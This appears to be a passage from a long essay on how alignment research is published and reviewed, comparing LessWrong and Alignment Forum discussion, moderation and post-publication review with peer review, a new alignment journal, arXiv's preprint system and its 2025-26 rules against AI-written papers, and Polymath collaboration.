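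Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed about takeoff after communicating better, partly because their views differed most about events nobody could check in time. Yudkowsky named things he considered more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years before the world ends and $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model. Christiano said he did not expect spending on that scale until after people had faced the main danger. He was happy to bet on rapid growth, but such a bet would be hard to pay out fairly. Christiano could collect if growth came first, while Yudkowsky could win only when the end of the world looked close, which Christiano himself found unsatisfying.

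The meanings of the terms also shifted. By Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which most people would call extremely fast. A commenter in *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* recalled thinking, around 2018, that this was completely different from the takeoff described in older writing, where an AI improves itself within days or months before anyone has seen anything comparable. The commenter found the older story implausible and later heard people say they had never predicted it. The same discussion includes a second-hand report that Christiano had come to think a slow takeoff, by his own definition, was only 40% likely. If the report is right, he had moved a long way towards expecting a fast takeoff, but not necessarily Yudkowsky's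 version of it.

In this case, the permanent record mostly helps each side find quotations that support its own memory of what the argument was about, and does less to show whether anyone changed their mind. The Olympiad forecasts avoided this problem because they defined the event before it happened.

### Authors who can close the discussion

Since 2018, LessWrong has let authors with enough karma delete comments on their own posts and ban users from commenting there. The developers hoped that people would write more if they could set the tone of the comments on their own posts. A public log records deletions and bans. A banned user can still reply in a separate post, and LessWrong lists later posts that link to an older one, so readers who look for the reply can find it, but most will probably look only at the comments.

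This lets an author end an argument in a way that a journal author cannot. It is most useful against a commenter who never stops. An author can also abuse it, because the author is a party to the argument and may find a correct objection as irritating as a bad one.

LessWrong's users argued for years about critics who comment constantly but write few posts. In 2023 the writer Duncan Sabien compared them to Socrates, who criticized other people's ideas without having to defend any of his own. The dispute peaked in August 2025, when Habryka banned a long-standing critic, known for asking authors for examples and definitions, from the whole site for three years. Habryka said he had spent about a hundred hours in most years since the site's relaunch trying to get the critic to comment in a way that Habryka thought was good for LessWrong.

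Supporters of a stricter policy emphasised that posts take more effort than comments, with one estimating that a post typically takes 10 to 100 times as much work. A critic can write "what do you mean by this?" in seconds, but the author may need an hour to answer. The same supporter argued that if writers find this too unpleasant, they stop posting, and the site is eventually left with its critics. On this view, a critic's tone and persistence matter even when each question is fair.

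Opponents replied that an objection is right or wrong however many posts the objector has written. One pointed to a comment of more than 3,000 words by the essayist Gwern Branwen, which had a score of 328, higher than most posts. He thought useful writing deserved credit wherever it appeared and effort alone deserved none. The person he was arguing with replied that Gwern was a very unusual commenter. That is true, but it does not address whether an objection is correct.

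That exchange also showed how such arguments go wrong when nobody has the authority to say which question is under discussion. A third participant had praised people who make "top-level contributions", and several replies later he and another participant were arguing about whether he had meant posts. He said his opponent had put words in his mouth, the opponent quoted his original comment back to him, and he ended by calling the opponent a "subversive".

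Both sides have a case, but theoretical alignment work probably depends more on tiresome questions than most subjects on the site do. In the coherence dispute, much of the progress came from people asking what "goal-directed" meant and whether "imply" was the right word. Shah was willing to answer, and Grace asked her questions in a way that made them easy to answer. A rule can protect authors from hostile repetition without preventing exchanges like theirs. The risk that it will prevent them is greatest when the author alone decides which questions are hostile, especially if the argument is in prose, where a missing definition may be the only error to find.

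## Review after publication

Journal editors ask other specialists to report on a manuscript and publish it only if the reports satisfy them. On LessWrong, critics see most posts only after publication. The Alignment Forum's administrators wrote in 2021 that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to improve a field's discussions, but that a well-designed forum was now more promising. On a forum, work appears at once, anyone can link to it, and many people rate its quality, which the administrators equated with "peer review".

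Peer reviewers may check that a proof is correct, judge whether the result matters, or help readers decide whether to read the paper closely. Forum votes and comments are a much more reliable guide to what to read than to whether a proof is correct.

### Dai's case for publishing first

In 2017 Dai argued in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* that forums filter research better than journals do. He was responding to the view that without peer review, academics would waste too much time on cranks and long-refuted ideas. Dai found both easy to spot on a forum. He could judge posts in his own specialty himself, and for the rest he looked at the votes and other people's comments before deciding whether to read on.

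A journal's editor picks a few reviewers, and if they miss a paper's point, the journal's readers never see the paper. On a forum every specialist can see everything in the field, so only one needs to recognise a promising idea and draw in the others. Dai added that public comments make people careful, because a foolish comment damages its writer's reputation.

Danco (2020), in *Let's just get rid of peer review*, quotes a proposal by two academics, Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright, to abolish review before publication. Scientists would decide for themselves when their work was ready and post it on something like a preprint archive.

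An academic replied to Dai that detecting cranks takes a lot of effort, and that he had given up doing it on LessWrong. Dai suggested reading only posts with many votes or with praise from people one trusts. But this relies on somebody else having read the post carefully first, and a post can collect votes for weeks without any comments, as happened with Kosoy and Diffractor's theory.

Another reader had published an article in which two anonymous reviewers found important flaws. The journal had given the reviewers a list of questions and required a couple of pages from each. This reader thought the reviewers might have ignored the article if it had only appeared online. This is a serious objection to Dai's view because a journal, unlike a forum, gets somebody to agree to look for errors.

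The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Problems with Calling Comments Post-Publication Peer Review* (2012) describes the same lack of incentive in science generally. A researcher who thinks a study is wrong gets academic credit for publishing a better one but little for reviewing the original.

Dai was wary of fixing this with academic rewards. He admitted that status motivated him too, but he expected any community that rewarded papers to end up counting them, because counting is easier than judging whether they helped. He also opposed basing grants on forum discussions, which he thought worked partly because no money depended on them. He preferred several research institutions with different cultures, so they would not all share the same blind spots.

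### Cohen's defence of peer review

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told effective altruists that comment sections and vote totals on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum did not amount to peer review. He thought researchers should read unreviewed work for ideas, but policymakers and funders should rely on work that had passed review.

Cohen mainly argued that almost every academic discipline has adopted peer review and that governments rely on it, so a small group that thinks it has found something better is probably wrong. He also suggested reasons why forums might do worse, though he said his case did not depend on them. Commenters may not be experts, and authors can ignore them because commenters cannot block publication. If a dispute stalls six replies deep, the post stands and nobody reads the dispute.

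One commenter answered that the spread of peer review shows only that it spreads well. A discipline can't drop a bad way of publishing as easily as a company can drop a bad tool. Cohen asked what would be better. His own definition of peer review also weakens the contrast with forum publishing. He counted general relativity as peer-reviewed because the physicists who could understand it came to accept it. A theorem on the Alignment Forum could pass the same test, but a reader would have trouble telling whether it had.

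Cohen's description of how a weak claim gains acceptance is more persuasive. Someone posts an intuition for the claim, and readers call it worth looking into. After enough people have said so, the claim starts to sound likely, and others build on it. He thought this had happened with the claim that an AI trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone, which he said nobody had defended in a peer-reviewed paper or academic book.

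He also complained about the reception of his own work. He had published a proof, at a leading conference on AI theory, that a certain kind of agent would reach at least human-level intelligence without aiming to kill everyone if one of its settings was high enough. The Alignment Forum post about it got 22 upvotes and one comment.

A researcher who had put another of Cohen's papers on a syllabus thought the forum's reaction was reasonable, because the proof relied on assumptions that made it much less relevant to real systems. The researcher said one assumption was that a human mentor knows the truth about the universe. Cohen replied that he had assumed nothing about the mentor, who could be a two-year-old or a corpse. The researcher noted his denial but insisted that the system would be only as safe as its mentor. The researcher's comment had become the most upvoted reply, which baffled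 Cohen because he thought its errors were easy to check.

The conference's reviewers had presumably concluded that the proof was correct, but a correct proof might still not matter for AI safety. Commenters debated whether it did, and the votes on their comments showed which side readers preferred, but not whether those readers had checked the paper.

### Krueger's case for writing papers

In 2023, David Krueger, the AI professor who warned about academics' low opinion of the forums, described his conversations with safety researchers outside universities. They told him they didn't need to publish in machine learning venues because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Krueger answered that strangers might have valuable expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. The safety researchers then said they didn't know how to write such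 papers, and finally that nobody had the time or desire to write them.

Krueger concluded that funders should fund researchers only if they produce work that outsiders can follow. He also suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing gives researchers a "moat", because newcomers have to talk to them and nobody more skilled makes their work obsolete.

Readers objected most to the description of the forums as a moat. One pointed out that anyone can open a forum post, while many journals charge for access. Another thought that if researchers were fooling themselves, it was more likely because they found formatting papers and dealing with reviewers boring, and so exaggerated the effort involved.

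A researcher who combines alignment with neuroscience thought that, for some projects, writing for a machine learning conference would cut the work people completed and shared with fellow specialists by at least half. This researcher believed that contacting neuroscientists directly had made far more of them aware of the ideas than papers would have. Some had replied that the researcher might be the first person to read their paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and the journal's reviewers.

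One of Krueger's supporters answered that few people are so energetic, and that a beginner without a doctorate is hard to take seriously without publications. The supporter added that authors undervalue papers because most of the benefit goes to other people. Another commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some of them could not say whether an article was wrong because they did not know what it was supposed to mean. Insiders' votes can't be used to detect this problem, because the people who vote are the ones who understood the article.

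Krueger was probably right that the forums were losing readers, but his remedy is risky. If funders pay only for papers, researchers have a reason to choose problems that suit a conference, and problems in agent foundations rarely do. About two years later, one supporter thought the field still neglected academic publishing, though it had moved considerably towards it.

### The annual Review

In LessWrong's annual Review, users reassess posts that are at least a year old by nominating them, writing reviews and then voting. According to *Review Voting Thread*, a review should ideally place a post in a wider conversation, describe its contribution and flaws, and say what work remains.

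The first Review produced 118 reviews. Halfway through the second, users had nominated 121 posts but written only 51 reviews. A careful review can take a day, far longer than nominating a post. One reviewer spent about eight hours assessing a paper on reading information out of a model's internal activity, half of them rereading the paper and earlier work. The reviewer also warned readers that the subject was outside their expertise.

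The final vote limits how many posts each person can strongly support. In the version LessWrong used in the early 2020s, each voter had 500 points to allocate. A vote of strength 1 used 1 point, strength 4 used 10 and strength 9 used 45, so a voter could give the top vote to at most 11 posts. This discourages people from voting 9 for everything they liked, and the delay lets some of the excitement of publication fade. The result shows which posts readers still value a year or more later, but voters don't have to check a post's proofs before voting for it.

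### Three volunteers

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wanted reviews closer to a journal's peer review reports. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), he wrote that he usually commented on posts close to his own research, or used them as a prompt for his own ideas. Good reviewing is different, and he thought that learning to do it would improve the field's work. Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret planned to review a range of posts, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and eventually write guidelines for an official process.

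John Wentworth replied that most forum posts explore unfinished ideas and should not face a hostile examination by default. But he wanted authors to be able to ask for one when they felt sure of a result, and readers to give more credit to posts that survived it. Another reader worried that public reviews would be so painful that they discouraged people from writing. Shimi agreed that the group should at least warn authors before publishing a review.

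The first review covered Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute". Kokotajlo had described five systems that people might build with existing methods and a trillion times more computing power (12 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), and argued that they would probably transform the world. In *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, Shimi reported that all three reviewers found the scenarios worrying. But they thought the post's relevance depended on the extra computing power arriving soon, a claim Kokotajlo had not defended. They also admitted that they had not fully studied the report he relied on.

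A member of LessWrong's team later agreed that this criticism misrepresented the post. The project was meant to test whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, and the results of its first attempt were mixed. The reviewers noticed where the post relied too heavily on its references, which a specialist might have overlooked, but they apparently misunderstood what the argument required.

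In June 2021, Perret wrote the second review, *Review of “Learning Normativity”*, about a research agenda by Abram Demski. The project then stopped. When a reader asked about it in early 2022, under *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, one of its members replied that it was "dead at the moment". None of the three had enough time for such detailed reviews.

### The 2023 request

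Habryka tried again in January 2023 with *Review AI Alignment posts*. He had hesitated to create an official process because the field had no shared standards and he lacked the time to run one well. He asked people who wanted more review to try it within the existing annual Review, where users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. The trial's reviews were mixed in with all the others, so its contribution is hard to measure.

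In an early vote, Alignment Forum members ranked five works near the top: the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge, Garrabrant's finite factored sets, two essays on how AI might go wrong, and one of the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo and Yudkowsky can't both have been right where they disagreed, so members who voted for their conversation were judging how important or interesting it was.

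Habryka had named Rohin Shah as someone who wanted more review, but Shah replied that he was not optimistic about it. He often found alignment posts confused or poorly argued, but he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, and would have found comments on the details more useful. He already gave authors such feedback in private, and estimated that doing so publicly would take perhaps ten times as much work because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds.

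One commenter pointed out that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the author to catch errors. Shah agreed but still did not expect them to catch much. A member of the LessWrong team suggested that detailed reviews might be most useful soon after publication and broader ones two years later. If so, the annual Review comes too late for the detailed reviews Shah wanted.

Another commenter had been thinking about a journal that would pay for careful reviews. It would reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks, whereas four months counted as good at existing venues. Somebody replied that others had suggested journals or conferences before, but had been too busy or had not known how to run one well.

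### A journal that pays its reviewers

Three years later, *An Alignment Journal* announced an attempt. The founders, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, regard reviewers' attention as the scarce resource and plan to pay for it. They chose to begin with foundational work, including the theory of agents and formal safety proofs.

Under one possible pay scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review came in before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. The founders expect to spend an average of about $3,000 a paper. At that rate, reviewing the 88 alignment posts nominated in 2023 would have cost $264,000, slightly less than the Alignment Research Center paid out in its prize contest.

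Some government researchers and foreign students cannot accept payment, though they could have the money sent to a charity. The founders also worry that reviewers will argue about how editors rate their work, and that other academics will see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket donations.

Reviewers for the Alignment Journal will stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors. If the editors accept the paper, the journal will publish the reviewers' names by default, along with a "reviewer abstract" in which one of them explains the paper's contribution, its weaknesses and who should read it. Authors who can't accept the abstract's wording may withdraw their paper.

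The founders tried this on the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference, at a cost of about $850 a paper. They had feared quarrels over the abstracts but saw very few. In one of the papers, Demski asks when an agent that uses updateless decision theory would choose to keep it. According to the reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, Demski proved that in certain "fair" problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Herrmann warned that the theorems need strong assumptions, that readers hoping for surprising mathematics may be disappointed, and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals. A newcomer could learn all this in a few minutes, but would have to search a post and its comments to learn the limits of Dai's original theory.

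Only accepted papers get an abstract. If the editors reject a paper, other researchers may never learn why unless a reviewer chooses to publish the objections, whereas objections on a forum stay beneath the post.

The Alignment Journal's rules on language models are looser than LessWrong's. Under its draft policy, authors and reviewers may use models freely but are responsible for every claim, and reviewers must say whether they used one. In an April 2026 post, the journal listed its plans for using models, which include suggesting reviewers to editors and flagging mistakes that an editor can check. Reviewers may receive an AI report on the paper, but only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence them.

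The same post describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which each of 22,977 papers received one AI review for under a dollar each. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and finding technical errors was among the measures with the largest gaps. The AI reviews were weaker at judging a paper's novelty and significance. Newer models may do better, but if the pattern holds, checking for errors will become cheap and the journal will spend most of its money on judging which work matters.

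The Alignment Journal's first advisers were Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute; Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind; and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. By late summer 2026 the journal had seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal that year. Eight senior editors, not the advisers, decide which papers to accept, and Vanessa Kosoy is one of the editors. Two philanthropic funds are paying for the journal's first year.

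The journal had also set its criteria for acceptance. A paper must be correct, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. Its claim should still matter without any particular model or dataset. Refutations and failed attempts at formalisation are welcome, but the editors will turn away research agendas and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They might therefore have rejected both posts that Shimi's group reviewed, as well as the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

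In late summer the journal still had no track record to judge. Authors must normally post a public preprint before submitting, and the journal will list the papers under review on its website. LessWrong's users could therefore discuss a paper while the paid reviewers read it, and comparing the errors that each group found would be a useful test.

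## Comparison with physics and mathematics preprints

Physicists circulated unreviewed papers for decades before LessWrong opened. They and many mathematicians now post them on arXiv, which has no comment threads, karma or members' list. If theoretical work needs those features, physicists and mathematicians should be worse off without them, but they also have journals, university posts and agreed ways of checking a result, any of which could make up for the lack.

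### Preprints before the web

A preprint is a paper made public before peer review. Particle physicists relied on preprints because printed journals were too slow. Ginsparg (2011), in *It was twenty years ago today*, recalls that authors mailed photocopies to a small number of people. Everyone else had to get copies from somebody on this "A-list", and beginners at less famous universities often saw nothing.

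Libraries made preprints easier to trace. According to O'Connell's *Physicists Thriving with Paperless Publishing*, the library at SLAC, an accelerator laboratory at Stanford, received about 3,000 preprints a year, and in 1968 it began moving its card catalogue into a database. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gave each preprint a registration number. *Formalizing Informal Communication* (Roth, 2025) argues that this gave preprints some of the functions of a publication. Physicists had cared little about credit and priority when they exchanged papers privately, but they could use a numbered preprint to establish who had a result first, and they could cite it.

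By the late 1980s physicists were typesetting their own papers in TeX, whose plain-text files are easy to email. Joanne Cohn, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, collected papers in one subfield by hand and forwarded them to more than a hundred people, most of them young. In June 1991 a physicist remarked to Paul Ginsparg that emailed papers might fill his own disk allocation while he was travelling. Ginsparg, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote a program that stored the papers centrally and sent out the full text only on request. He expected about 100 papers a year, but 400 arrived in the first six months after the archive opened that August.

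Ginsparg had planned to delete each paper after three months, by which time the photocopies would have reached readers. A colleague argued that getting a paper from the server was easier than finding a photocopy in one's own office, so Ginsparg never turned deletion on. Anyone with a network connection could now read a paper as soon as the A-list could, and physicists in poorer countries told him that they finally felt in the loop. Their messages don't show how much more research they did as a result.

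Mathematicians joined arXiv one subject at a time. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016), a sociological study of arXiv, quotes Ginsparg as saying that Dave Morrison suggested a section for algebraic geometry in 1992 and became its moderator. Others who proposed new subjects also became their moderators. A typical section had 1,000 to 2,000 core users, whereas the Alignment Forum had at most about 100 members in 2021.

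### From submission to listing

Suppose the graduate student with a small result about agents that predict one another now wants to put it on arXiv. She registers, chooses a subject category and asks an established author in that field to endorse her. The endorser has to vouch that she belongs in the field but doesn't have to check her proof. According to *Math Endorsement*, an author in mathematics may be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional email address and claim a paper that a co-author has already submitted.

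Software then examines the paper. In the system that Reyes-Galindo described, a classifier compared the paper's technical terms with those in each category's existing papers. If one term is 20 times as common in category A as in category B, and another is 5 times as common in B as in A, the two terms together favour A by 20/5, or 4 to 1. A second filter measured the frequencies of the most common words, which vary with a writer's training. Ginsparg built the classifier to sort papers by subject. He was surprised that the papers it could not place were often fringe science, and he called it "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering".

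A volunteer moderator also looks briefly at the paper. arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page describes a typical day as ten papers in about ten minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes online. Otherwise the moderator can move it to another category or recommend rejection. arXiv rejected slightly under 1% of physics submissions in the year to June 2015.

arXiv generally publishes papers at 20:00 US Eastern time if they arrive by 14:00, according to its *Submission Guidelines*. It publishes new papers from Sunday to Thursday and assigns each a permanent identifier on publication, according to *Availability of submissions*.

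| Feature | arXiv preprint | Post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | People with an endorsement in the subject | LessWrong: anyone who registers, with a check of the first post. Alignment Forum: members, and others with approval |
| Unit of work | A self-contained paper | Anything from a brief note to a long series |
| Time to publication | Usually a few hours to a few days | Immediate for established users and members |
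| Public comments | None on the server | Threads under each post |
| Votes | None | Weighted by karma, with a second score for the Alignment Forum |
| Ranking | Roughly by order of arrival within a subject | Mostly by votes and age, with some recommendations |
| Versions | Numbered, with the old ones still available | The author edits the post in place |
| Citation | Permanent identifier | Web address |
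| Credit for commenters | An acknowledgement, if the author gives one | A name, a score and a link for each comment |

### Why arXiv has no comments or votes

In April 2016 arXiv surveyed its users and received 36,000 responses. Rieger, Steinhart and Cooper (2016) report that 36% thought it important to let readers rate papers, and another 36% thought it unimportant or something arXiv should not do. Opinion on letting readers comment split 35% to 34%. Ratings appealed more to people under 30 (42%) than to people over 60 (28%), but opinions about comments did not clearly differ by age.

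Most of the written answers opposed comments, some strongly. But fewer than one in ten respondents answered any given open question, and people with strong objections are probably more likely to write. The survey's other results are a better guide to why arXiv stayed as it was. Ninety-five percent of respondents were satisfied with it, and 72% wanted it to concentrate on making papers available quickly.

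Adding comments to arXiv would also have required staff. Even supporters of the idea wanted moderation and verified accounts to prevent a free-for-all, and arXiv then had about six full-time employees, plus volunteers. On LessWrong, Habryka spent a hundred hours a year on one commenter, which suggests how much time moderation can take.

The mathematician Izabella Laba objected to comments on arXiv on grounds of fairness. In UBC's *Reboot of legendary physics site could shape open science* (2016), she pointed out that a blog post can get very different responses depending on whether its author is a man or a woman. Comments would bring the same bias into professional evaluations. Pseudonyms give some protection on LessWrong, but a physicist looking for a job needs papers under their own name.

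Readers of arXiv argue about papers at seminars, by email, on blogs and in later papers. Marra (2017) found 21 commenting tools and similar resources that astrophysicists and physicists had built, mostly since 2004, so some of them wanted public discussion. But with so many places to comment, a critic could not count on the author or other readers seeing an objection. Salamon hoped to solve this problem with a single site.

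Email works well for correcting an error in a preprint, because the author can post a new version within days. Other readers see the correction but usually not the argument that led to it. If the disagreement is serious, the critic can write a paper and get academic credit for it, which few people get for a comment on LessWrong.

### Half-formed ideas, priority and the record

arXiv is a poor place for an idea that is not yet a paper. Its moderators may turn away research proposals and drafts that need a lot of revision, and Reyes-Galindo describes their minimum standard as whether a competent journal editor would send the paper to referees. Nesov's puzzle about a predictor and a coin would probably have failed this test in 2009, because he had no general theory to go with it. In physics, people can develop such an idea in private until somebody has enough for a paper. Ginsparg recalls that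 emails between colleagues often became the first draft of an article. This suits people who have colleagues better than it suits an independent researcher like Dai.

arXiv is better at establishing priority, since each paper has a date and an identifier. *On how the Cyberspace arose to fulfill theoretical physicists' needs* (2017), a physicist's recollections, describes registration on arXiv as having gained equal status with publication in a leading journal. The date stamp works only because physicists accept it. As Ginsparg notes, the life sciences traditionally recognised only a refereed article as a claim to priority, which may have discouraged them from using preprint servers at all.

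Forum comments are dated too, and they record Nesov's contribution to updateless decision theory. If Dai had written a preprint instead, he would almost certainly have thanked Nesov, but the exchange in which they worked out who had contributed what would probably have stayed in private email.

The record of changes is clearer on arXiv than on the forums. Shah changed the title of his post on coherence theorems, so a new reader may wonder why commenters are arguing about the word "imply". On arXiv, the first version would still have the old title.

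### Complaints about gatekeeping

Peter Hase's complaint about the Alignment Forum has older counterparts in physics. Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate, accused arXiv of blacklisting, and a website collected similar accusations from independent scientists. Ginsparg denied that arXiv targeted particular authors, but said its software flagged topics long "past their sell-by date". He defined the community arXiv serves as "our friends and the friends of our friends". The Alignment Forum's administrators used a similar test when they looked for newcomers whose work already excited several members.

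The Alignment Forum was much more selective than arXiv. arXiv's moderators are supposed to accept a paper when in doubt, and one of them told Reyes-Galindo that he had rejected three to five papers in ten years. Unlike an unpromoted LessWrong post, a paper that arXiv accepts can harm its author's reputation. Moderators put papers that seem to interest no research community into "general physics" or "general mathematics". arXiv's website describes general physics like any other category, but many physicists associate it with crackpots.

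Reyes-Galindo discusses a paper with unusual mathematical techniques that moderators moved to general physics, although its author worked at a respected institution. A scientist who knew the techniques did not think the author was a crank, but said that one of the diagrams was the kind that makes physicists think "crackpot!" Style apparently counted against the author, but Ginsparg said that he would have found it very hard to move a paper from someone at that institution.

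The software could also reinforce the moderators' habits, because it is trained partly on their decisions and they then see its results. The moderators doubted that it strongly influenced them, and Reyes-Galindo did not test whether it did. The Alignment Forum had a similar feedback loop without such software, since members promoted the work of people who might later become members.

arXiv gives rejected authors little explanation. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, most appeals take up to two weeks, authors receive no detailed feedback, and they cannot appeal again. Hase might have found this familiar, but as a doctoral student in 2020 he could have passed arXiv's first barrier with a university email address. Someone without a university does not have that option. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argued that the endorsement rule puts some groups at a disadvantage.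 The researcher had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv's support staff answered that they could not make exceptions. LessWrong requires neither a university nor an endorser, so this researcher could at least have published there and looked for readers.

### Papers written with AI

arXiv tightened its rules or their enforcement four times between October 2025 and October 2026. In *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section announced that it would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The Decoder explains that such papers were once rare and good, but had become some of the easiest for AI "paper factories" to produce. Hase's review of 70 interpretability papers would now have to pass peer review before arXiv would consider it.

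In January 2026, arXiv stopped treating a university email address as enough for a first submission. Library Learning Space (2026) quotes Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, as saying that the new rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

In May arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to nonexistent papers. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm each suspension and that authors can appeal. According to CERN Courier (2026), some returning authors will first have to get papers, typically three, through peer review elsewhere.

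The fourth change, on 1 October 2026, limited everybody to two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the numbers behind the limit. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so monthly submissions doubled in about eight years and then again in two. At one minute per paper, the September 2026 submissions would take one moderator about 670 hours. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small proportion of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

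Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can get around it by taking turns submitting. But someone who mass-produces papers alone would have to recruit willing co-authors to do this.

LessWrong's moderators responded to a similar surge of AI-written posts with labels and an automatic detector. arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. It can also refer an author with a doubtful paper to a journal for an independent check. LessWrong could hardly do this, because alignment research had no journal of its own until 2026.

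STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to find out whether authors understand their own papers. Its *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them, and might then be unable to answer questions about their results. For the 2027 conference, each person may be an author of at most five submissions. The organisers publish every submission with its authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models and should disclose how they used them.

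Authors must also record a video about the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author visible. The video stays private, and reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The limit of five papers per author did not keep submissions down. The previous two conferences had drawn about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list shows 1,665. A limit per author does little if the growth comes from many people who each send one or two papers. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, although outside reviewers share the work.

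Forum authors have long published openly and faced questions about what they meant. A thread tests an author's understanding better than a video in one way, because readers can ask about the weakest step, whereas someone making a video chooses what to explain. Shah's answers about what "goal-directed" meant revealed more than a prepared talk would have. But a forum author can paste a reader's question into a language model and post the reply, which is harder to do on camera.

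### Design and the institutions behind it

The physicists who used Ginsparg's server in 1992 had the same jobs, journals and interests as the year before, so the server almost certainly caused the wider access. The effect of list position on citations also seems to come from design, since it appeared even when a paper reached the top by accident. Both effects concern who reads a paper, and they make it more plausible that LessWrong's ranking affected who read its posts.

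Physicists were sharing unreviewed papers decades before the preprint server existed. Medicine adopted preprints more slowly, which suggests that a server spreads the practice most easily where researchers already accept it. Dai's early mailing-list posts on decision theory fit this pattern.

arXiv's light moderation depends heavily on other institutions. A moderator can spend a minute on a paper because a university has usually trained its author and a journal's referees may later spend days on it. *Innovation in Scholarly Communication* (2008) describes journals in particle physics as "keeper-of-the-records" and the field's "interface with officialdom". Physicists could therefore read one another's preprints for news and leave the formal judgement of quality to journals. The Alignment Forum's administrators had no comparable system to rely on, which partly explains their high bar for members.

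The lack of journals also explains why comments mattered more on the forums. Comment threads substituted for referees and seminars, and many authors would have lost the only public criticism they were likely to get if the Alignment Forum had opened without them in 2018. Physicists would have gained only one more place to argue if arXiv had added comments in 2016. Their success without comments does not show that alignment researchers could have done without them too.

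Agreed standards of proof mattered on both kinds of site. The FairBot result appeared both as a preprint and on LessWrong, and its proof was equally convincing in both places. No proof could settle the dispute over coherence theorems, so it would probably have lasted as long on arXiv.

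## Comparison with Polymath and other open collaborations in mathematics

Mathematicians post finished papers on arXiv and argue about them elsewhere. In February 2009, the month LessWrong's test version went up, some of them tried doing research in public comments. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medalist, had asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem together, then proposed one. He called the experiment Polymath. Participants shared half-formed ideas and replied quickly, as in LessWrong's decision theory threads, but they were mostly professional mathematicians working on a single problem.

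### The first problem

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about trying to mark squares on a noughts and crosses board without making a line. Each square of an ordinary board has a label of two digits from 1 to 3, for its row and column. A board in *n* dimensions has 3<sup>*n*</sup> squares, each labelled with *n* digits. A *combinatorial line* is the three squares you get by replacing one or more digits of a label with *x*, then letting *x* be 1, 2 and 3. On the ordinary board, 2*x* gives the middle row (21, 22, 23) and *xx* gives a diagonal (11, 22, 33). The other diagonal (13, 22, 31) doesn't count, because one digit rises while the other falls.

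A player who wants to avoid these lines can mark six of the nine squares. Larger boards are gradually less forgiving:

| Dimensions | Squares | Most squares without a line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| 4 | 81 | 52 | 64% |
| 5 | 243 | 150 | 62% |
| 6 | 729 | 450 | 62% |

By the theorem, the share eventually falls below any positive percentage, and the same holds for boards with sides longer than three. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but the proof relied on ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run. Gowers wanted an *elementary* proof, meaning one that reasons directly about the squares, though such proofs can be very hard. He started with boards of side three and an approach he had been unable to make work alone. Either a proof or a good explanation of why the approach failed would count as success.

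Gowers asked participants for short comments with one idea each, especially unfinished ideas, and told them not to go away and calculate on paper. He hoped the group would act as a "super-mathematician" and solve the problem without any one person having to think very hard. But Ryan O'Donnell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told Rehmeyer (2010), in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, that contributing even a little took him four or five hours of thought every day. Gowers worked hard too, and afterwards he doubted the super-mathematician idea.

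The comments still saved time. Someone working alone may explore an idea in detail and see why it was bound to fail only after the calculations don't work. In a group, someone else may see the reason at once. Gowers compared ordinary research to pushing a car and Polymath to driving one.

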